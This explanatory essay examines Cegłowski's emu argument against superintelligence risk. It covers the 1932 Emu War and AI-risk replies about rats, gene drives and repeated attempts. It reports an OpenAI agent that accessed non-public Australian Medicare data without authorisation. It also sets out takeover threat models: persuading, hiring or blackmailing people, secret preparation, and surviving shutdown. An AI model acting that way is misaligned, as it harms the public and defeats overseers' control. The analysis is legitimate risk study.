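# Cegłowski's argument from emus against superintelligence risk

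## What does the argument from emus say, and where does it fit among Cegłowski's objections?

The argument from emus is an objection to the claim that a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human across nearly all cognitive tasks, could overpower humanity. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made it in a 2016 talk. His example was the Emu War, the Australian army's attempt to cull emus in Western Australia in November and December 1932. The soldiers had machine guns and trucks, but by Cegłowski's account the emus won. The argument is that greater intelligence does not guarantee victory, so a machine that outthinks people might still fail to defeat them. The passage is only four short paragraphs, mostly jokes, but it addresses an inference that the case for AI risk depends on, the step from an AI's greater intelligence to its power over humans.

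### The talk and its target

Cegłowski was born in Warsaw in 1975 and lives in San Francisco, where he runs Pinboard, a small paid bookmarking site. Between 2013 and 2017 he gave a series of conference talks criticizing the habits of the technology industry. One of these was "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", a 45-minute talk at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He put the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). That December the group blog Boing Boing (2016) recommended the talk and called the fear of apocalyptic computers a "fundamentally evidence-free, fuzzy idea". Weeks later Gray (2017) answered it point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

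Cegłowski's target is *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As Cegłowski describes it, Bostrom argues that an intelligence explosion, in which a machine reaches and passes the human level in a very short time, is "both dangerous and inevitable given a set of modest assumptions". Cegłowski counts six of these and gives them names of his own:

1. Proof of Concept: thinking minds exist, so a thinking mind is possible.
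2. No Quantum Shenanigans: the brain is an ordinary, if extraordinarily complicated, configuration of matter, and electronics could in principle reproduce what it does.
3. Many Possible Minds: the space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. (Evolution had no direct path to the motorcycle, Cegłowski remarks, but a motorcycle is faster than a cheetah.)
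4. Plenty of Room at the Top: hardware can still become smaller and faster by several orders of magnitude.
5. Computer-Like Time Scales: an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and could move into a redesigned version of itself without relearning everything at a human pace.
6. Recursive Self-Improvement: whatever goals an AI had, it would find it useful to improve its own design, so that each version would be better at making the next.

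If all six premises are accepted, a runaway process follows. Cegłowski illustrates it with a robot that tells jokes. Its designers go home for the weekend, and the robot repeatedly recompiles itself to be a little funnier and a little smarter. On Monday it tells them a joke so good that they die laughing, and eventually everyone else does too. He admits that this is a caricature. He says he wants to "vaccinate" his listeners against the argument rather than convince them of it.

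The six premises establish at most that a very intelligent machine will arrive soon. For a catastrophe, the machine must also have aims that conflict with human survival and the means to prevail. Cegłowski includes both in his retelling, but he leaves them unnumbered, under the heading "Conclusion: RAAAAAAR!" He reports the view that an AI's values would not resemble ours unless somebody carefully put them there. In his retelling, the machine also models human emotions so well that it can persuade people to give it access to factories, synthesise DNA to order, or connect it to the Internet, where it can hack whatever it likes. A takeover (an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes) depends on this step from intelligence to power.

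In the emu passage Cegłowski does not deny any of his six premises. One can accept that brains are matter, that hardware will improve and that an AI could quickly redesign itself, and still hold that the resulting mind would lose a fight with humanity. Whether a superintelligence could overpower anyone also matters just as much if recursive self-improvement is a fantasy, since engineers might still build one slowly and by ordinary means.

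### Two cats and the emus

Before turning to emus, Cegłowski gives two examples about cats. In one, the physicist Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into a carrier. He knows a lot about cats and can model this one's behaviour, but if it does not want to go in, he cannot make it, even if he had devoted his career to studying feline motivation. Cegłowski expects the complaint that this example is cheating because Hawking is disabled. He replies that a new AI would have no body. It would sit on a server and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". He also doubts that talking would work, because if the gap in intelligence is big enough, nothing guarantees that the AI could think like a human, any more than humans can think like cats.

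Other parts of the talk are hard to reconcile with this. Cegłowski describes himself as "an incredibly persuadable person" and recalls radio programmes that convinced him a UFO was about to abduct him. He says the very clever people who believe in superintelligence "can argue you into the ground". In a later objection he grants an AI "powers of hyperpersuasion", which it uses to get brownies. Because people can follow arguments, they are open to a kind of pressure that does not work on a cat.

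In the example of Einstein's cat, Cegłowski gives the genius a working, "burly, muscular" body. If the cat refuses to cooperate, Einstein's genius is no help and he has to use physical force, and a cat can hold its own in that kind of struggle. Cegłowski concludes that even an embodied AI might struggle to get people to do what it wants.

Both cats face a lone human with bare hands, but humans owe their position among the animals to cooperation and tools, which an AI would presumably use too. The argument from emus addresses this objection. Cegłowski says that even groups of humans "using all their wiles and technology" can fail against less intelligent creatures. His example is Australia's attempt to massacre its emus to help struggling farmers. The Australians sent soldiers in fast pickup trucks with machine guns on the back, but the emus "avoided pitched battles, dispersed, and melted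 into the landscape". The emus won what Cegłowski describes as a war "from which Australia has never recovered".

Cegłowski tells this story deadpan, describing birds running away in the vocabulary of guerrilla warfare, and nobody in Zagreb can have thought that Australia still lay in ruins. But the passage opens with a serious sentence about groups and technology, which holds up as long as the campaign took place and failed.

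In all three cases, the human represents the AI and the animal represents humanity. Hawking and Einstein want an animal to comply and have no wish to hurt it, whereas the Australians wanted to kill the emus. An AI bent on takeover might try persuasion, coercion or killing, and Cegłowski has one example of each.

### What the argument proves

Without the jokes, the passage contains a short deductive argument. This is its weak version:

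1. Humans are much more intelligent than emus.
2. A group of humans with guns and trucks fought emus and failed.
3. Therefore superior intelligence, even with organisation and technology behind it, does not guarantee victory.

A bolder conclusion needs more premises. The strong version goes like this:

1. Humans are much more intelligent than emus, and a group of them with guns and trucks failed against emus.
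2. A superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stood to emus, in whatever respects decided that campaign.
3. Such conflicts usually end as that campaign did.
4. Therefore a superintelligence would probably fail against humans.

The weak version needs only one counterexample because it targets the universal claim that the more intelligent side always wins. The strong version is about what usually happens, and a single case is very poor evidence of that, especially when the speaker chose it because the more intelligent side lost. The failure in 1932 also gives no reason to think that the gap between a superintelligence and a human would resemble the gap between a human and an emu.

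Cegłowski's wording fits the weak version. He says that groups of humans "can" find themselves stymied, that an embodied AI "might" struggle, and that there is "no guarantee" it could think like us. This version defeats the position he attributes to Bostrom, because if victory is not guaranteed, then disaster is not inevitable, however modest the assumptions. But he lists the passage among his arguments against superintelligence "as a risk to humanity", and the weak version is less effective for that purpose, because people can worry about a risk without claiming that anything is inevitable.

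Let *q* be the probability that people build a superintelligence whose aims conflict with their survival, and let *p* be the probability that it prevails if they do. The risk of disaster by this route is *q* × *p*. The weak version of the argument shows that *p* is less than 1. The strong version, if it worked, would put *p* below one half. If *q* is 10 per cent, to take an illustrative figure, lowering *p* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, which is still more than people would accept when boarding an aeroplane.

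Cegłowski opens with a risk that deserved analysis even though nobody had shown that it was certain. In 1945, as American physicists prepared to test the atomic bomb, someone asked whether the explosion might set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Cegłowski calls this "a legitimate concern". The physicists analyzed the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. He says they could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of conflicts between unequal minds, and one failed emu cull is a poor substitute for such a theory.

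Cegłowski does have a reply later in the talk, where he complains that AI alarmists talk themselves into strange conclusions by multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. That complaint would apply if *p* were tiny, but the Emu War gives no reason to think it is, since it is compatible with any value of *p* short of certainty. Cegłowski can fairly claim to have shifted the burden of proof. Anyone who relies on the step from intelligence to power must give some account of how the more intelligent party would win, and cannot treat winning as part of what "more intelligent" means.

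### The other objections

Cegłowski divides his objections into inside and outside arguments, and he explains the difference with a parable. People in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. One can take the inside view and examine their evidence, or take the outside view and notice the robes, the remote compound and the creepy way they speak in unison. His inside arguments are about the content of the case for AI risk, and his outside arguments are about what believing it does to people.

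Cegłowski's ten outside arguments concern the people who believe in superintelligence and the effects of that belief. He says it makes malaria and poverty look trivial beside trillions of future lives, and gives clever people an excuse to try to take over the world before a machine does. He regards it as a religion, with a God, a Devil, several kinds of immortality and an appeal for funds. In his account, believers also come to suspect that they live in a simulation, win credit from one another for outlandish ideas, and favour collecting as much data as possible, while neglecting the harm that people already do with surveillance and careless automation. Even if all of this is true, a superintelligence could still be able to overpower humanity. The outside arguments are reasons to distrust the judgement of those who make the case for superintelligence risk. That distrust is relevant because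 nobody can check the case by experiment (Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers"), but it has no bearing on how a conflict with a superintelligence would go.

The inside arguments number eleven, and they attack different links in the chain:

| Link | Cegłowski's arguments | What he claims |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of intelligence | Wooly Definitions | Nobody can define intelligence, so nobody knows whether there could be much more of it |
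| Power | Hawking's Cat, Einstein's Cat, Emus | Greater intelligence does not ensure getting one's way |
| Motivation | Complex Motivations, My Roommate | A complex mind would have complex aims, or might not bother |
| Self-improvement | Actual AI, Brain Surgery, Childhood | An AI has no single part to tweak over and over, and minds take time to mature |
| Collective knowledge | Gilligan's Island | Capability belongs to civilisations more than to single minds |
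| Safe design | Slavic Pessimism | People cannot build anything securely |

Cegłowski complains that the word "intelligence" covers everything from proficiency with language to skill at designing AI. He doubts that intelligence is like processor speed, so that a smart enough entity could emulate any less intelligent one. He suggests that human-level intelligence may be a trade-off, and that anything much smarter might sink into existential despair. He can't take these doubts too far, because the argument from emus requires that we can at least rank people above birds.

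Cegłowski's objections about motivation target the orthogonality thesis, which he states as the view that even very complex beings can have simple motivations. The usual illustration is a machine that cares only about making paper clips and uses human bodies for the iron. Cegłowski thinks such a machine would more likely write poems about paper clips. He also gives the example of a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. If he is right about motivation, the question of power no longer matters, because nobody needs to defeat an AI that has no wish to fight.

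Cegłowski also questioned whether an AI could improve itself. He observed in 2016 that AI had succeeded where engineers trained relatively simple neural networks on massive amounts of data. The results were opaque, and there was nothing in them to tweak "short of retraining on even more data". He pointed out that he cannot find the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery and operate on it to become the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived, and an AI may be just as interconnected. He added that intelligent creatures need long childhoods, so people might have to babysit an AI for decades.

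These claims look weak after METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. However, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The improvement comes through research and the training of new models, which Cegłowski's remark about retraining partly allowed for, and it is slower than the weekend of recompiling he describes for his robot. Still, as his objections to self-improvement lose force,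 his case depends more on his objections to the step from intelligence to power.

The argument from Slavic pessimism fits oddly among Cegłowski's objections because it gives people a reason to worry about superintelligence. "We can't even build a secure webcam," he says, and he recalls how an attacker exploited a flaw in a project on Ethereum, a system for turning contracts into software, and drained tens of millions of dollars. He therefore doubts that anyone could write down a set of values that would survive thousands of rounds of self-modification, especially when the proponents say that we get only one chance. This is a good reason to doubt that people can make a superintelligence safe, but it would be reassuring only if the same incompetence kept them from building one at all, which Cegłowski does not argue. He can consistently hold that people will build a superintelligence badly and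 that it will then lose, but then the reassurance has to come from his arguments about cats and emus.

Finally, the argument from Gilligan's Island affects how one should read the emu case. It is named after an American television comedy about castaways, including a brilliant Professor who can make a radio out of coconuts but cannot build a boat. Cegłowski says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would likewise need centuries to make microchips again. He argues that AI alarmists treat intelligence as a property of individual minds, when much of it lies in cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people have built up over generations and that no individual could invent alone.

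If that is right, the emus were up against an industrial civilisation's machine guns rather than the soldiers' brains. The soldiers had only as much of that civilisation's capability as their government chose to send. If the government sent very little, the failure is little evidence of what the whole civilisation could have done to the birds, which weakens the argument from emus. The same point can also help Cegłowski, since a new superintelligence might resemble the Professor, with a great mind but no factories, facing billions of people who have all of them. How far the example supports him therefore depends on what the army committed to the campaign, what it was trying to achieve, and why it stopped.

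## What happened in the Emu War, and does it match Cegłowski's account?

Cegłowski is right that the Emu War happened and that it failed as a cull, but he greatly exaggerates the military force involved. The Australian government sent three soldiers with two machine guns, on terms meant to cost it nothing extra, and first recalled them because of newspaper reports. Western Australians later killed far more emus with rifles, and eventually used a fence to keep most of the rest off the wheat.

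### The campaign

After the First World War, Australia settled returned soldiers on farms, many on poor land in Western Australia. Wheat prices collapsed in the Depression, and the federal government promised a subsidy that it then failed to get through parliament. The worst emu damage was around Campion, on the outer edge of the wheat belt, where more than a quarter of farmers had already abandoned their land, according to Harper's *Brigadier Gwynydd Meredith*. Drought then brought emus in from the interior in search of food and water. The usual estimate is 20,000 birds, though the settlers estimated at least 7,000, according to a cable from Perth in the Rotorua Morning Post's *Emus in Thousands* (1932). The birds flattened the crops and broke fences, which let in rabbits.

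The settlers knew from the war what machine guns could do, and they asked the Defence Minister, Sir George Pearce, for some. Pearce explained his decision to the Senate on 18 November, according to Hansard (1932), the record of parliamentary debates. Farmers had told him that rifles were useless because a flock scattered after one or two birds fell. He would not give army guns to civilians, so he sent three soldiers with the guns. Under an arrangement with the farmers, the state government agreed to pay for the rail fares and ammunition.

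Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery commanded a sergeant and a gunner. They had two Lewis guns (First World War light machine guns) and 10,000 rounds. On 2 November they found a flock of about 50 emus, out of range. Settlers tried to drive the birds towards the guns, but the flock split up and ran, and the soldiers killed only a few. Two days later the party hid near a dam while about 1,000 emus approached. According to MeatEater's *The Great Emu War of 1932*, the gunner held his fire until the birds were within 100 yards. He killed about twelve before the gun jammed and the others escaped.

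By 8 November the soldiers had fired 2,500 rounds. Forces News gives estimates of 50 to 500 birds killed, with the higher figure coming from the settlers. Newspapers in the eastern states reported that only a few had died. The Auckland Star's *Win for Emus* (1932) reported that one member of parliament asked who was paying for "this farce" and another called out that the emus had won every round. Pearce withdrew the guns, and later told the Senate he had done so because he assumed the press reports were correct.

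They were probably too gloomy. The army's commandant in Perth reported that the party had killed more than 300 emus, according to the Waikato Times' *Emu War Again* (1932). The state's premier and the farmers also protested that hot weather was bringing the birds in by the thousand. Pearce relented, and Meredith resumed shooting on 13 November.

Meredith's men killed about 40 emus in the first two days and very few on the third. The birds had become wary and often stayed just out of gun range. But they still had to drink, and the soldiers did better when they waited beside water. By 2 December he was reporting about 100 kills a week. The campaign ended on 10 December. MeatEater says it ended after the harvest, while Harper says the authorities thought the shooting was too inefficient to continue.

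### How many birds died, and did it help the wheat?

Meredith claimed 986 kills for 9,860 rounds, and said another 2,500 birds had died of their wounds. The 986 kills would be about 5 per cent of the emus if there were 20,000, or 14 per cent if there were only 7,000. Adding the birds he said died of their wounds brings the total to 3,486, which is 17 per cent of the larger estimate and half of the smaller one.

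The historian Murray Johnson, whose 2006 article in the *Journal of Australian Studies* is the fullest account of the campaign, did not trust these numbers. Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won* quotes his objection that nobody could have known accurately how many birds the soldiers had wounded. Some of the wounded evidently lived, since a farmer who ran down an emu with his truck told Meredith he had found five bullets in it, apparently from the first phase. The count of confirmed kills is suspicious too, because it comes to exactly one for every ten rounds. It is also hard to reconcile with reports from the field. If the first phase killed 300 birds, the second must have killed 686 in four weeks, or about 170 a week, well above the 100 a week that Meredith was reporting near the end.

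The operation was very small, even if one accepts every claimed kill. A Lewis gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, according to Sandboxx's *No, Australia never lost the ‘Great Emu War’ of 1932*. At that rate, one gun would take about eighteen minutes to fire the 9,860 rounds that were used over more than five weeks.

Johnson also thought it "highly probable" that the soldiers had made the crop losses worse, because the birds trampled ripening wheat whenever the guns opened fire. This is plausible. A 1953 newspaper account said that emus trample a hundred plants for every one they eat, and if so, frightening a flock across a field could easily destroy more wheat than leaving it to feed. But closer to the time, in August 1935, the *Coolgardie Miner*, a Western Australian newspaper, reported that the method had "proved effective and saved what remained of the wheat". The farmers seem to have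 agreed, because they asked for machine guns again in later years. Nobody appears to have compared fields where the soldiers fired with fields where they did not, so the question remains open. Ambushes at water, away from the crops, would presumably have caused less trampling.

### Cegłowski's version

Cegłowski is right about the decade and the struggling farmers. But the "motorized units of Australian army troops" in his text on Idle Words were three men. (Harper counts four, including Meredith, but Pearce told the Senate that he had agreed to send three.) Australia did not use all its "wiles and technology", since it had an air force and thousands of other soldiers and sent none of them.

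Cegłowski's pickup trucks with machine guns on the back have some basis in the newspapers of 1932. The settlers originally asked for guns "to be mounted on motor trucks", and on 8 November a member of parliament asked about press reports that men were hunting emus in this way, as Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1932) records. Meredith mounted a gun on a truck once, but the truck could not gain on the birds, and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. According to Scientific American's *The Great Emu War*, an emu's body then caught in the steering, and the truck swerved and wrecked part of a fence. Cegłowski presents this one failed experiment as the army's usual way of fighting.

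The "guerrilla tactics" echo an old joke by the Australian ornithologist Dominic Serventy, who wrote that "the emu command had evidently ordered guerrilla tactics" and that its army had split into countless small units. The joke has a real military point, because a machine gun is most useful against a mass of targets, and a flock running in every direction soon stops being a mass. But the emus were scattering because somebody was shooting at them. At the dam a thousand of them walked towards a hidden gun, and most survived because it jammed. The closest they came to a tactic was learning to keep their distance, which many hunted animals do.

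Cegłowski's argument is stronger without the joke about emus planning a guerrilla campaign, because a bird that wins by running away is a clearer example of winning without intelligence.

Cegłowski also says that the emus humiliated and demoralized the enemy. They did humiliate it: an opposition senator mocked Pearce as the minister of the "emu war", and Meredith compared the birds to tanks. But the farmers were not demoralized, since they demanded the guns back, and Meredith was shooting again within a week.

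### Bounties, bullets and fences

Cegłowski ends his story with the emus' victory, but the farmers' conflict with them lasted for decades. Western Australia had been paying bounties for dead emus since 1923. In six months of 1934, hunters claimed 57,034 bounties, about 58 times the number of kills Meredith claimed.

The bounties probably covered a much wider area than Campion, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 1934 total is nearly three times the 20,000 birds that supposedly invaded the district. The Manawatu Standard's *Invasion by Emus* (1935) reported that a single local authority near Geraldton, the Northampton Road Board, had paid for more than 4,000 birds. Northampton is hundreds of kilometres from Campion, and its board's total was more than four times the number of emus the soldiers claimed to have killed.

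The bounty hunters did not need a better weapon than the Lewis gun. Pearce had heard that rifles were ineffective because the birds scattered after the first shots. That may well be true for one party facing one flock, but scattering matters much less when many people are shooting in many places for months. At the rate Meredith claimed, about a dozen parties like his could have matched the 1934 total in six months. That estimate is optimistic, because thirst had driven the emus to his guns and his figures are doubtful, but it suggests how little the army had committed.

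The government refused later requests for soldiers, but in 1950 the army minister released 500,000 rounds of rifle ammunition to farmers, fifty times Meredith's supply. MeatEater reports that 284,704 emus were killed in Western Australia between 1945 and 1960, or roughly 18,000 a year. This did not end the problem, and the state turned to fencing. It spent £52,000 on 135 miles of fence around the wheat-growing areas, and later extensions have brought the length to nearly 850 miles. Popular Science describes the fence as effective at restricting the emus' movements, though it has also damaged the habitats and migration routes of other native animals. Fencing avoids the difficulty of shooting running birds. The farmers had decades to arrive at this solution, which is relevant to the reply that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side.

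### Who won?

The answer depends on what one thinks the campaign was for, and the people involved wanted different things.

| Aim | Result in 1932 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a large share of the emus | Failed: about 5 per cent of 20,000 birds, on Meredith's own count | Hunters killed many more, but emus remained numerous |
| Save the wheat | Disputed | Largely achieved by fencing |
| Show that the government was helping | Ridicule in the east, support among the farmers | The campaign became an international joke |
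| Exterminate the emus | Failed | Failed on the mainland |

Pearce's stated aim was to save the crops. Johnson suggested that the expedition may also have been propaganda, to show that the government was helping its former soldiers. A cinematographer went with the troops, and British Movietone News' *Western Australia Makes War on Emus* (1933) showed farmers with machine guns and dead birds in the wheat. If the government also hoped to calm the state's secession movement, it failed. Western Australians, who had more serious grievances than the emus, voted by about two to one in April 1933 to leave the federation.

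Sandboxx argues that Australia won in the long run, because farmers shot tens of thousands of emus, the fence kept others out, and a 1999 national law now protects the survivors from people. That is a fair judgement of who has power over whom. But anyone who wanted to get rid of the emus failed, since Scientific American puts their number across Australia at more than 600,000.

The settlers did write of eliminating "the emu pest" in their cable of October 1932, so Cegłowski's word "massacre" has some basis. Pearce had a much more limited aim, and defended the shooting as a way to protect that season's crops.

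People had already exterminated emus on Australia's islands, however, with much simpler weapons. King Island, in Bass Strait, had a small emu that sealers hunted for food with dogs, and it had vanished from the wild by about 1805. A French expedition had taken some island emus to Paris, where the last of them died in 1822. The Kangaroo Island emu was extinct by about 1827, after hunting and probably also the burning of its habitat. Settlers hunted the Tasmanian emu with dogs and guns, and it disappeared from the wild around the mid-nineteenth century. The Tasmanian date is the least certain, partly because people also brought emus from the mainland.

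These hunters mostly wanted meat, and they wiped the birds out without machine guns or a plan to do so. There is no reason to think the island emus were less intelligent than those at Campion. But their populations were small and they could not escape across the sea, whereas the mainland birds could retreat into a vast interior where nobody grew wheat.

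## How have AI-risk writers answered the argument, and do their replies hold?

Gray, replying for MIRI, answers Cegłowski's arguments about cats, emus and castaways one by one. Gray takes the argument from emus to mean that even an AI much cleverer than people would have a poorer chance of beating them, which is closer to the strong version of the argument than to the weak one. Gray's disagreement with Cegłowski rests partly on the belief that more computational ability leads to more power, other things being equal. Because of that qualification, Gray is not claiming that intelligence always wins, and a single failed cull cannot refute the belief.

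AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the step from intelligence to power before looking for gaps in it. In that version, a superhuman AI would gradually come to control the future without a battle, by accumulating power and resources more easily than humans because it is far more intelligent. The Emu War is a poor guide to that kind of contest. The farmers and the emus did compete for wheat, but a fence eventually settled that contest in the farmers' favour.

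### Rats

Gray's main answer to the emu argument is that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party". People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Gray thinks people could probably engineer a disease that would kill every rat if they weren't worried about the side effects.

Rats still live in most of the world's cities, but people have had much more success removing them from islands. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, compiled the reported attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from islands up to 2019. Rats were the most common target, with 820 attempts on 666 islands. Spatz and colleagues counted 545 successes and 74 failures, a success rate of 88 per cent. They excluded another 135 cases in which rats later came back. Counting those as failures lowers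 the rate to 72 per cent.

The history also fits Gray's claim about repetition. Conservationists developed suitable poisons in the 1970s and learned to spread bait from the air in the 1990s. Their success rate improved only slightly, but the area they treated each year grew exponentially, because they moved on to larger and more difficult islands. On one of these, Macquarie Island, they removed black rats, rabbits and cats from 12,800 hectares, according to *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*.

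Most of the successful rat eradications were much smaller, with a median area of about 10 hectares, and just 49 of the 545 took place on islands where people live. Birand, Hay and colleagues (2026) explain in *The LAST Mile* why the remaining cases are hard. Poison can kill more than 90 per cent of an island's rodents and still fail, because the survivors can restore the population within weeks or months. Some survivors avoid the bait, and others live where it never lands. Rats on a small island, like the emus of King Island, have nowhere to go and no neighbours to replace them, whereas city rats can move elsewhere and be replaced by rats from nearby.

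Unlike the rats, though, the humans have studied their opponents after a failure to plan the next attempt. An operation in 2011 failed to clear rats from Henderson Island, a 43-square-kilometre island in the South Pacific. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* describes how researchers then used genetic data to estimate how many rats had survived, since a handful of survivors would call for only minor changes to the baiting, while hundreds would call for a new plan.

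### Mosquitoes and gene drives

Gray's other example is the mosquito, which one could cite, like the emu, as proof that speed and numbers defeat brains. Gray replies that people have learned to give male mosquitoes a gene that makes them father only sons, who carry the gene in turn. This is a gene drive, a genetic element that biases its own inheritance and can therefore spread even while it harms the population. It would work like this:

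1. An ordinary male's offspring are half sons and half daughters. A carrier's are all sons, and all of them carry the gene.
2. If both males have equally many offspring, the carrier has twice as many sons. The ratio of carriers to ordinary males therefore doubles in each generation. If carriers are a share *x* of the males now, their share in the next generation is 2*x*/(1 + *x*).
3. Only females that mate with ordinary males have daughters. In a population that would otherwise stay level, the number of females therefore shrinks to a fraction 1 − *x* of what it was.
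4. As *x* approaches 1, hardly any daughters hatch, and the population dies out for lack of females.

If carriers start as 1 per cent of males, the decline is slow at first and then very fast:

| Generation | Carriers among males | Females remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% |
| 5 | 24% | 74% |
| 7 | 56% | 34% |
| 8 | 72% | 15% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.7% |

This arithmetic assumes that mosquitoes mate at random, that the gene does not weaken its carriers, and that the population evolves no resistance. It also leaves out that larvae survive better when they are less crowded, which would slow the decline. Resistance is the most relevant complication for Cegłowski's argument, because natural selection can defeat a clever weapon without any intelligence.

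Gray wrote in 2017 that people had "recently developed the ability" to release such mosquitoes. Nearly ten years later, gene drives against malaria are still a research project. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reported in June that scientists in Tanzania regard the technology as promising. Their project would alter mosquitoes so that they cannot transmit the malaria parasite, rather than wipe them out. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries still need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. In November, *Malaria control* (2026) described gene-drive research as "nearing Africa". Gray's confidence about rats looks premature, because the technique is further behind in mammals. Birand and colleagues report that gene drives have so far proved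 inefficient in mammals or have not transferred to them, and that modelling suggests even a fast-spreading one could need a decade or more to clear about 200,000 mice from an island.

One explanation for the delay helps Gray. Rosen (2026), in *Mosquitoes are a choice*, argues that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people lack the courage to use it. If so, mosquitoes survive partly because humans are holding back, and an AI bent on takeover might not. But malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, so humans already have a very strong motive to act, and their caution is partly about consequences that nobody can predict. A superintelligence would also have to worry about weapons it had never tried outside a laboratory. Rosen also notes that the United States eliminated malaria in the twentieth century. It did so without eradicating its mosquitoes,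 so the more intelligent side got what it wanted without winning a war of extermination, as the wheat farmers did against the emus.

### Who gets a second round?

The reply never mentions that Gray's pests cannot eliminate their attackers. When the Henderson operation failed, conservationists lost money and time but could plan another attempt. An AI that tried to seize power and failed would be in a much worse position, because people could shut it down, look for the same fault in other systems and tighten their security.

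An AI's chance of taking over depends heavily on whether it can try again after failing. As a rough illustration, if each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, an AI with ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure leaves it with only a one-in-five chance of being able to try again, its overall chance is about 12 per cent. Learning would also change the odds between attempts, and humans learn very differently from rats. The emus at Campion learned to keep their distance from guns, but people can investigate a failed attack, publish what they find and pass laws.

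The same reasoning applies in reverse, because the humans get no second round if the first attempt succeeds. Gray recognises this elsewhere in the reply, when explaining why some questions call for more argument and less experiment. A full test of a badly designed aeroplane may kill the test pilot, and Gray treats existential risks as the extreme case of this problem. Cegłowski complains that the proponents of AI risk say "we only get one chance" to make a superintelligence safe. Anyone who believes that cannot also rely on repeated encounters, unless the early ones are small enough for both sides to survive.

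The AI side could still have the advantage of repetition if a defeated AI had successors with similar aims, built by the same company or a rival, that could read accounts of how it lost. An AI might also avoid an early defeat by waiting. In a scenario of Bostrom's that Cegłowski describes in his talk on Idle Words, the program prepares in secret until it can strike everywhere at once. Humans would then have no failed attempts to learn from. Gray's principle is therefore sound for conflicts in which the more intelligent side can survive a defeat, and whether a superintelligence could do so depends on how closely people are watching it and whether they can switch it off.

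### Acting without a body

Gray replies to the cat example that in a modern economy "an internet connection is enough". Software can trade shares, send email, make telephone calls, rent computers and hire people. An AI could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to put a cat in a carrier. Einstein could also do it without force if he had time to train the cat with rewards. More importantly, people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so text alone is enough to persuade, hire or blackmail them.

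Cegłowski also expects an AI without a body to work through people, so he and Gray disagree only about how much of a handicap that is.

A recent incident is relevant here. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the company's models accessed government sites without authorisation during training and evaluation, and apologises.

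So Gray is right that software doesn't need a body to do things in the world that its owners never authorised. The incident is much weaker evidence that software could win a conflict, because nobody was trying to stop the agent at the time and there is no sign that it was trying to defeat anyone. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications minor. The agent also didn't have to persuade, hire or blackmail anyone, so the incident doesn't test that part of Gray's reply.

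The aftermath is relevant to who learns from a first round. The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a regulator with the power to punish companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) also reports that the planned standards would cover "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with developers' intentions. The emus made no comparable response to machine guns, but the humans were slow. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The agency noticed the email the following afternoon. By then twelve weeks had passed, and the government learned of the breach only because the agent's own developer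 had looked for it and reported it.

### Copies, factories and wars

Cegłowski's castaways show that a lone genius cannot rebuild a civilisation's technology. Gray answers that an AI would not be alone, and suggests imagining an Einstein on every server in the building. Each could pass on what it learned to the rest, new copies would arrive fully trained, and all could start from humanity's accumulated knowledge. In Gray's example, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has had 100,000 consultations. Britain's National Health Service handles about that many patients in 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from a year of its data would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of practice.

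This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence belongs to groups, because copies that share their learning would have something like a cumulative culture. It is weaker against the rest of the example. Intel's stranded engineers would have colleagues and know how microchips work, but they would lack factories, and copying the engineers would not supply any. A server full of Einsteins would likewise depend on electricity and hardware that other people own, at least until it could buy them, take them or trick someone into handing them over. Gray's answer to the castaways therefore relies on the earlier answer about acting through the internet. Copies may also share faults, so that a weakness people find in one exposes the others.

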